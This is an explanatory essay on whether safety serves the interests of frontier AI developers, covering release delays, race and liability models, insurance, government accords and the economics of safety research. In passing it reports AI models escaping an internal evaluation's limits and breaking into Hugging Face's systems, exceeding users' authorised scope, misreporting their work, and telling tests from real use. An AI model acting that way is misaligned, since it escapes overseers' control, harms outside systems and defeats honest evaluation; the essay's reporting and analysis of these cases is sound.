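# Why leaders of AI developers do or do not see safety as serving their interests

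## What it means for safety to serve a developer's interest

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. They can also do serious harm if someone misuses or steals them, or if a model acts outside the limits its developer set. Safety work is whatever a developer does to make such harm less likely, including testing and monitoring models, guarding them against theft, and training them to stay within their instructions.

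The law leaves much safety work to the companies' discretion. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. They also found that most risk management was still voluntary, so how much safety work a developer does depends a good deal on whether its leaders think the work is good for them.

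### Who decides on a delay

The choice is clearest when a model is close to release and more safety work would delay it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this choice in late September 2026 and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within the scope users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off between making a model respect its limits and keeping it from becoming lazy when a task gets difficult. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its newer safety requirements slow its releases.

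Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

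Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was being rewritten by August 2026, but the advisory group and the board committee still appear in the company's November account. The safety staff therefore supply evidence and advice, while the chief executive and a few colleagues make the decision. Directors can question that decision afterwards or replace the people who made it.

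Investors don't vote on particular releases, but they supply money and can sell their shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Before the company's stock market listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares lower. A chief executive who expects that reaction may feel pressure from investors long before any shareholder complains.

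### Three interests and three gaps

Whether delay "serves" a developer can be judged against three kinds of interest. *Perceived interest* is what a firm's leaders believe would serve them and the firm. The *firm's own interest* is what would serve the firm's goals if its leaders judged the risks and costs as well as the evidence at the time allowed, although a sound decision can still turn out badly. The *public interest* includes everyone's gains and losses, even those of people who never bought the product.

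Between these lie three gaps, and each can lead a developer to release a model too early.

The *perception gap* is the difference between perceived interest and the firm's own interest. Leaders may think a model is safer than it is, or that rivals are closer than they are. Anthropic acknowledges that it could misjudge a model's safety in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

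The *agency gap* is the difference between what serves a firm's leaders personally and what serves the firm. A chief executive has a personal interest in their salary, shareholding, reputation and perhaps place in history, none of which necessarily rises or falls with the company's success.

The *externality gap* is the difference between the firm's own interest and the public's, which arises because others bear part of the harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. The people harmed would bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay for.

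### When delay pays

A simple rule shows how the gaps work. Let Δp be the amount by which extra safety work reduces the chance of an accident, L the loss that the decider would bear if the accident happened, and C the cost of the delay to the decider. Delay pays when

Δp × L > C

The left side is the loss the decider can expect to avoid, allowing for the chance that it would never have happened. The result depends on whose figures are used. The firm's interest is calculated from its own losses and costs and the best available estimate of Δp. Perceived interest is calculated from what the leaders believe these values are, and a leader thinking only of personal gain counts only their own losses and costs as L and C. For the public interest, L must also include outsiders' losses.

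Delaying a model for safety can postpone sales or lose them to a competitor, and the safety work takes computing power and staff. Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. When Anthropic announced its delay, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, many of whom would otherwise have been building models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

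Most of these costs depend on the firm's *social position*, meaning its relations with rivals, investors and suppliers, governments, customers, staff and the public. OpenAI observed in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that selling safe products is generally good business, since nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes, but that firms developing similar products can feel pressure to rush. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the research paper behind that post, describes this as a collective action problem in which many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, but competition weakens each one's incentive to get there. In terms of the rule, a close rival raises C. Losing six weeks would matter little to a firm with a two-year lead, but Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American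 developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Even whether C is positive or negative can be uncertain. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the company announced its delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index compiler MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliges index funds to buy it. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from the delay.

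### Two firms that ship for different reasons

These figures are invented for illustration. In both cases, delay would cost the firm $0.5 billion and cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost outsiders $400 billion.

| | Case A: leaders misjudge the risk | Case B: the firm bears little of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay to the firm | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
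| True cut in the chance of an accident | 1 point | 1 point |
| Cut that the leaders believe in | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| Firm's loss in an accident | $100bn | $20bn |
| What delay is really worth to the firm | $1bn | $0.2bn |
| What the leaders think it is worth | $0.3bn | $0.2bn |
| What delay is worth to outsiders | $4bn | $4bn |
| Leaders' choice | Ship | Ship |

In Case A, the firm would gain twice what delay costs. Its leaders ship anyway because they believe the extra work would achieve less than a third of what it actually would, so they expect a gain of only $0.3 billion for a cost of $0.5 billion. The leaders in Case B correctly judge that delay would cost their firm more than the $0.2 billion (one per cent of $20 billion) it would gain. Counting the firm's own gains and costs, but not what customers lose by waiting, delay would benefit the public by $4.5 billion in Case A and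 $3.7 billion in Case B.

An outside observer can't tell the firm's motive just from seeing it ship without doing the extra work. The remedies differ, though. In Case A, better information is enough. The leaders would wait if they believed the work would cut the risk by more than half a percentage point, because the delay costs $500 million, or half a per cent of $100 billion. The leaders in Case B already have this information, so either a regulator has to require the work or the law has to make the firm pay for more of the harm. If the firm had to pay for all of it, its stake would rise from $20 billion to $420 billion, and delay would be worth $4.2 billion to it.

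Full liability would also work in Case A, even on the leaders' mistaken estimate, because 0.3% of $500 billion is $1.5 billion, three times the cost of waiting. So a government that can't tell which kind of firm it faces has some reason to prefer liability to persuasion. That holds only if the firm could pay and its leaders don't underrate the work even more badly. If their estimate were below a tenth of a percentage point, they would ship despite full liability.

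Neither column covers leaders who gain from speed at the firm's expense. Suppose the leaders in Case A know perfectly well that delay would cut the chance by a full point. A chief executive might still ship, because a launch this quarter lifts the price of shares that he or she is about to sell, or secures a reputation for having got there first, while any accident would come later and hurt the shareholders and staff who stayed. More information wouldn't help here. Making the firm liable would help only as far as the firm's losses reached the chief executive personally. The board would have to pay its leaders differently, or overrule them. (The agency gap can also run the other way: a leader who dreads personal blame may hold back a model that the firm would do better to release.)

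### Limits of the rule

There is no established value for Δp. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that is an estimate of the total risk, not of how much six weeks of work at one company would reduce it. People who have thought hard about the matter disagree widely. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, doubts that this is possible without many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, he thinks it would probably take an international agreement. On his view, a few weeks of work at one developer would do little by themselves to reduce the risk.

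Tests don't settle the true figure either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In the illustration, leaders believed the figure was 0.3 points when it was actually 1. Real disagreements are far wider, and a perception gap is hard to demonstrate without agreement on the true figure.

A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces figures from the S-1 showing that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Together these would cover about a third of the outsiders' losses in the illustration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's market value much higher, at around $1.3 trillion at the end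 of November, but that value rests on expected sales, and a disaster bad enough to produce such claims would presumably destroy much of it. Because their liability is limited, shareholders can lose no more than their stake. Past that point L stops growing, so an accident that does ten times as much harm to the public is no worse for the firm. The rule therefore works least well for the largest accidents, which are the ones that people concerned about frontier AI fear most.

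Finally, leaders may want things other than profit, and so may the firm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If a firm takes such a duty seriously, it should include part of outsiders' losses in its own L. Even a small part could change its decision. In Case B, the firm would choose delay if it counted each dollar of outsiders' losses as worth more than seven and a half cents of its own. The S-1's cover pages give no weights for these interests, so leaders have wide discretion over how to balance them.

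Other aims can also favour speed. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a careful company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead. For a leader who believes this, losing ground is a danger to the public, and a delay that makes one model safer might make the world less safe. Whether a delay makes the world safer overall depends heavily on whether this belief is right, and the belief is a convenient one for someone who runs a company in a race.

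### Five explanations

People who run, study or criticise these companies offer five main explanations of why leaders do or do not see safety as serving their interests:

- Competition, investors and governments decide, because they set what a delay costs and how much of the harm a firm has to pay for, and most leaders in the same position would choose alike.
- Safety already pays, because customers, staff and regulators reward careful developers, so a leader who neglects it has misread the business.
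- Formal control decides, because the choice depends on who can appoint, overrule or dismiss the chief executive and on what duties the law gives them.
- Internal culture decides, because an organisation's habits determine whether bad news about a model reaches the top and how seriously anyone there takes it.
- Leaders believe what suits them, because people who stand to gain from speed come, often quite sincerely, to judge the risks of speed as small.

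## The view that competition, investors and governments decide

On this view, it makes little difference who runs a frontier developer or what powers its board has. A new chief executive would face the same rivals, investors and laws as the last one, so C and L in the rule above would be much the same. Leaders who ignore these constraints will run short of money or lose their best staff, and another company will replace theirs at the frontier.

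If this view is right, most of the danger comes from the externality gap, so better-informed leaders or more independent directors would change little. People who want safer AI would then do better to work on the law.

### Who pays for the frontier

On this view, the computing power to train a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and very big investors can fund it, and they need a return. A cloud company has little reason to spend billions on a developer that might refuse to release the result for reasons beyond legal risk, when it could back a less scrupulous developer or train a model itself. So even a company founded for the sake of safety has to behave like one that maximises profit. Otherwise it loses its computing power, and then its researchers, to other developers. This happens even if nobody is greedy, because developers that put profit second can't keep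 competing.

The finances of the mid-2020s fit this account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150% of its revenue. A company spending at that rate has to keep raising money from investors. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected enormous growth. Formal authority also proved weak against financial pressure and staff opposition. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, and Altman soon returned to his job.

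Still, this argument overstates investors' control. Investors need only a return good enough to keep them from leaving, so a developer doesn't have to maximize returns. A developer with many willing backers can turn down the most demanding ones, and one with enough cash doesn't need to ask for more. Anthropic had plenty of cash in the middle of 2026, and its outside shareholders don't choose all of its directors. For the argument to hold, something else must prevent a company with some freedom from using it, and competition between developers might do so.

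### A race in which nobody makes a mistake

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

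A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. It gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. Now one team considers cutting its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, which is worth about 0.0067. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. So the team cuts, and its rival does the same. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and the cutting stops when the gain equals the cost. For n teams that happens at

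s = µ / (e × n)

or 0.75 here. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained any ground. But one race in four now ends in disaster, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

Competition alone produces this result, which is why the model is so useful to people who hold this view. Both teams know the odds and act in their own interest, so neither a perception gap nor an agency gap explains the result, and the team that causes the disaster also suffers its effects.

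The teams do even worse when they learn more about each other. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. In the first row, it sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 sets its safety at 0.25 and takes a 75% risk of disaster. When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. The runner-up has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, so the leader can stay in front only by lowering its own safety to 0.2. A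 leader that was ahead by 1 or more could stay in front with complete safety.

The last row contains an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also point out. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves. Frontier developers are probably closest to the right-hand column, since they publish test scores and can try each other's released models.

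But it doesn't follow from the model that leaders make no difference, because all the teams in it want the same things to the same degree. Enmity is partly an attitude, and leaders can differ in it. A chief executive who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe will accept more risk than one who thinks it would be a disappointment, even if their companies are in identical positions. In the left-hand column, halving enmity removes the risk entirely. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to human-level general AI first.

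### When care is the rational choice

Real developers also release one model after another, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when a company in this situation would rationally take care. Their condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* is

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

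Here p is how likely the company thinks its rival is to be careful. The company's payoff is a if both are careful, b if only the company is, c (which no longer means capability) if it rushes while the rival is careful, and d if both rush.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let a = 10, b = 0, c = 12 and d = 4. If the rival is careful, rushing earns 12 instead of 10. If the rival rushes, rushing earns 4 instead of 0. Even a company that fully trusts its rival to be careful does better by rushing, so both companies rush and get 4 each, when they would have got 10 each if both had been careful. Now suppose the law imposes a penalty of 3 for rushing, which lowers c to 9 and d to 1. Care becomes the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. A penalty above 4 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

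Penalties are only one way to change the numbers. OpenAI's summary of the research gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs wouldn't fit, so c is low. Electronics firms have to use lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so b is not so bad, because a firm that complies doesn't lose those sales to one that won't. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up and paid for their own inspectorate. Their d was low, since another accident anywhere could have damaged all of them.

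Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they generally don't abandon safety tests to get there. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make the companies pay for more of their failures. This supports the view that outside pressures decide whether leaders see safety as serving their interests. It is also a fairly hopeful explanation, because governments have changed the pressures on whole industries before.

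Two of their qualifications count against a strict version of the view. They assume that being first is worth a lot, but concede that companies which enter later can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, to study a bad case, but say they don't find this plausible and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A developer that assumes its rivals will always rush has set p at zero, and in the example with a penalty of 3 it would then rush too.

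### Who bears the cost of ordinary accidents

Competition can also make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use the provider's model as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

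The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The provider bears no direct losses from accidents, so it gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Bargaining leaves the provider with only part of that gain. Suppose it charges a subscription and has enough bargaining power to get half. Suppose also that the value of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount, and that the agencies still do some training themselves. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then does about a quarter of the safety work that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each bargains separately.

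The agencies, by contrast, aim for more safety than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot gains partly by taking customers from the others. With five agencies, fairly similar services (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs that halve whenever safety data double, they aim for about 50% more. That is still slightly less than the level that would maximise profits and consumers' gains together, a measure that leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

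Frontier developers are the provider when they sell models to other businesses. Tsoy's result supports the idea that position matters, since the same desire for profit leads to different amounts of care depending on who pays for accidents. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it leaves out races between developers, and it also excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore applies better to bad advice from chatbots than to the accidents that most worry people about frontier AI.

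### Losses too large to pay

For the largest accidents, limited liability matters more. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when it doesn't own enough to compensate the people it harms. Such a firm has less reason to prevent an accident, as the rule above implies, and may have no reason to limit the damage. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets could take a precaution that would reduce the harm from an accident from $400 billion to $200 billion. The public would save $200 billion, but the firm would save nothing, because it would lose all its assets either way.

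Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asked which developers a $20 billion bill would bankrupt. That is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on 2025 finances, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, while smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors. This part of the analysis is now out of date because the leading companies have grown so fast. Anthropic's cash alone would now cover such a bill more than five times over, though it would not cover a bill of several hundred billion dollars.

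Insurance can restore some of the lost incentive. If there is a 1% chance each year of a $20 billion claim, an insurer needs to charge at least $200 million a year to cover it. Safety work that halves the chance would then save the developer about $100 million a year, even if no accident happens. Insurance turns a distant and uncertain loss into a regular bill that a finance director can see. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found that firms with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve matters.

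The insurance would have to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to insure against losses that it would never pay. The insurer would also have to inspect its customers, who might otherwise take less care once insured. Ordinary business policies do little to help because they almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout on any one claim. Trout therefore proposes requiring cover only for catastrophes, from a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. An underwriter might be expected to like the idea, but it does fit the problem. Cover of $20 billion would still leave most of a $400 billion accident unpaid.

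Trout had expected limited liability to be the main distortion in the industry but concluded that it wasn't. Trout thinks Altman and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is only an intuition, but it poses a problem for the view that leaders' positions determine what they do. If an extra $80 billion at stake wouldn't change these leaders' behavior, they are not weighing their firms' losses very closely, and something about the leaders themselves must be part of the explanation.

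### The government's part

Governments can change both what developers gain from safety and what they lose by it. They decide who pays after an accident, and they can forbid a release or require every developer to wait, so that none loses ground by waiting. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the federal government has mostly asked for voluntary commitments. President Biden's White House obtained commitments on testing from leading developers in 2023. President Trump signed an order on frontier models in June 2026, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes its voluntary framework as partly a continuation of that approach, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

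The companies had some influence over the order. A draft gave the government 90 days to review powerful models. PPC Land reported that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry, and that the final version allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised four layers of checks:

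- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that reads the audits and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump has refused to slow AI development. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that his administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and that he prefers what he called "tremendous self-policing". Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

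The accord has since gained some deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. When the accord was signed, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, but the deadlines announced in December are still commitments by the companies.

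The accord could raise p in the condition for rational care. A developer might trust its rivals more if outside auditors checked them and it learned what the auditors found. But the accord doesn't make rushing less profitable, and earlier attempts at self-policing suggest this matters. Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear operators' inspectorate with Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry ran for itself. The inspectorate has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. Responsible Care had no such arrangement with a regulator.

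Liability may matter more than the accord. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts adds that the group is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation into several of these companies. If officials or courts decide that existing law makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause, L will rise for all of them at once, without new legislation.

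As the June order shows, the companies helped to shape the rules they now face, so it is hard to treat government as a fixed part of a firm's surroundings. People who hold this view would answer that a company under pressure from competitors and investors would lobby for lighter rules, and that is often true. But a company can also lobby for stricter rules on everyone, so that its own caution puts it at less of a disadvantage, and its leaders have to decide which to ask for.

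### Why similar firms act differently

The main objection is that firms in similar positions don't all act the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI face much the same rivals and American laws. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic was still restricting its Mythos model to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, according to Fortune, and in November it postponed a training run. A company that cared only about winning could have released the model more widely and gone ahead with the run.

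Defenders of this view could answer that no two companies are in the same position. Google can pay for AI out of a hugely profitable advertising business, xAI has the backing of the world's richest man, and Anthropic sells heavily to businesses that may value caution. These differences are real, but anyone who looks hard enough after the event can find one to explain any difference in behaviour, and then no evidence could count against the view.

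A better answer is that differences between leaders have less effect on what firms do as the stakes rise. Suppose that a delay would save each of two firms $0.2 billion in expected losses. The first firm's leaders would give up a further $1 billion for safety, and the second firm's leaders would give up nothing. If the delay costs $0.5 billion, the first firm waits and the second ships. If it costs $5 billion, both ship, and their leaders' different attitudes to safety no longer show in what the firms do. On this account, the restraint that developers have shown so far is evidence of how they act when they can afford restraint.

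The answer assumes that the first firm's leaders would still give up only $1 billion to avoid the danger, but that amount might rise. More capable models can earn more, but they can also do more harm. Leaders who would give up $1 billion to avoid a moderate danger might give up $5 billion to avoid a much greater one, and then the first firm would still wait. So the differences shrink only if the commercial prize grows faster than the leaders' concern about the danger. Neither the race model nor the economics of liability establishes which will grow faster.

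In the race model, a developer can be careful without losing its lead only if it is far ahead. If position decides how careful developers are, they should behave more alike when they are close in the race and less alike when one is far ahead. A developer that gave up a great deal to slow down, with a close rival ready to overtake it and no law or customer demanding the delay, would be strong evidence against this view.

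## The view that safety already pays

Competition would make developers more careful if customers preferred careful suppliers, and Dario Amodei argues that they do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune in late 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand. If he is right, C in the rule above is often negative, meaning that the safety work brings in more money than it costs. A competent leader would then do it even without thinking much about accidents, and neglecting it would be a business mistake.

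### How care can earn money

A bank that lets a model work on its accounts needs the model to do what staff ask and nothing more. Developers compete to offer this. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of models operating a computer, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with the newer GPT-6 Astra. Faults found after release are also expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from two business customers, so a failure that drove either of them away would hurt its revenue.

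Few people know how to build frontier models, and those who do can choose where they work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams expected a good reputation for safety to help a company attract them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies are scared that their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys". Pressure from staff covers more kinds of harm than pressure from customers, because a researcher may care about harm to strangers as well as about whether the product works. But it doesn't always favour caution, since the employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 wanted Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive.

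Accidents can also get a developer sued. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the limits of an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October eight states were suing OpenAI and asking the court to stop it testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Such an order could hurt a developer far more than a few weeks' delay.

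Evidence of lost sales is harder to find. In the third quarter of 2026, when the Hugging Face attack happened, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%, which thezvi counts as a slowdown, and the company struggled relative to OpenAI. According to thezvi, this was mostly due to model quality, as people disliked several of the Claude models but were impressed by Astra. One quarter is weak evidence, but customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI much.

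The damage from an accident also falls on companies that did not cause it. Anthropic has told investors that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer therefore has good reason to want rules for everyone, but its own care protects it less than it might expect.

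A good safety record ought to help with regulators as well, but Anthropic's experience in the United States has been discouraging. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that White House staff came to see it as an obstacle. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Leaders have to deal with the government in office, though a different one might treat a cautious company better.

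The evidence on investors points both ways. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, thinks AI companies call for caution partly to win over investors before selling shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. But on thezvi's reading, Anthropic's S-1 played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, which it would have had good reason to advertise if investors rewarded expensive precautions. Investors may like a company to have a reputation for caution but not want to pay for precautions.

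### Whether careful companies pull others up

Amodei also claims that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. He told a Senate subcommittee in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that Anthropic aimed to "lead by example" in developing and publishing safety techniques. The idea is that once one company adopts a practice, customers and staff start to expect it from rivals, who adopt it to keep up.

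Two years later he could point to some results. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises a newspaper article in which he wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies like Anthropic's on disclosing how they test models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure, it added Microsoft to the list and noted that these companies were still competing vigorously. This counts against the most pessimistic accounts of the race between AI developers.

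It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's example was the cause, since the White House was asking all of them for commitments on testing in 2023. Publishing a policy also demands less of a company than holding back a model. In the same article, Amodei himself argued that companies' incentives to be open might change as models became more powerful, so a law might be necessary to keep them disclosing. On that account, safety serves companies' interests for now but might stop doing so when it matters more.

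### Which safety work pays

Delaney and colleagues tried to find out how much of AI companies' safety work improves their products and how much only protects people who never bought them. They collected the 80 relevant papers they could find by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each to the research area that fitted it best.

| Research area | What the work tries to do | Papers |
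|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where answers are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what is happening inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
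| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at certain dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deceptive AI and try out remedies on them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
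| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm from a model that may not share its developer's aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked how work in each area would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its models. The largest area, human feedback, does well on all three. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult users. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to improve much in three areas: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Those areas accounted for three papers in total.

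The count leaves out unpublished work, and a company might keep a technique secret because it is commercially valuable or because publishing it would help attackers. Interpretability, with 19 papers, had a less obvious commercial use than human feedback, although some governments were considering rules that would require companies to explain automated decisions. The analysis also excludes by design what leaders and staff value, so it doesn't show whether a company wanted to do unprofitable research.

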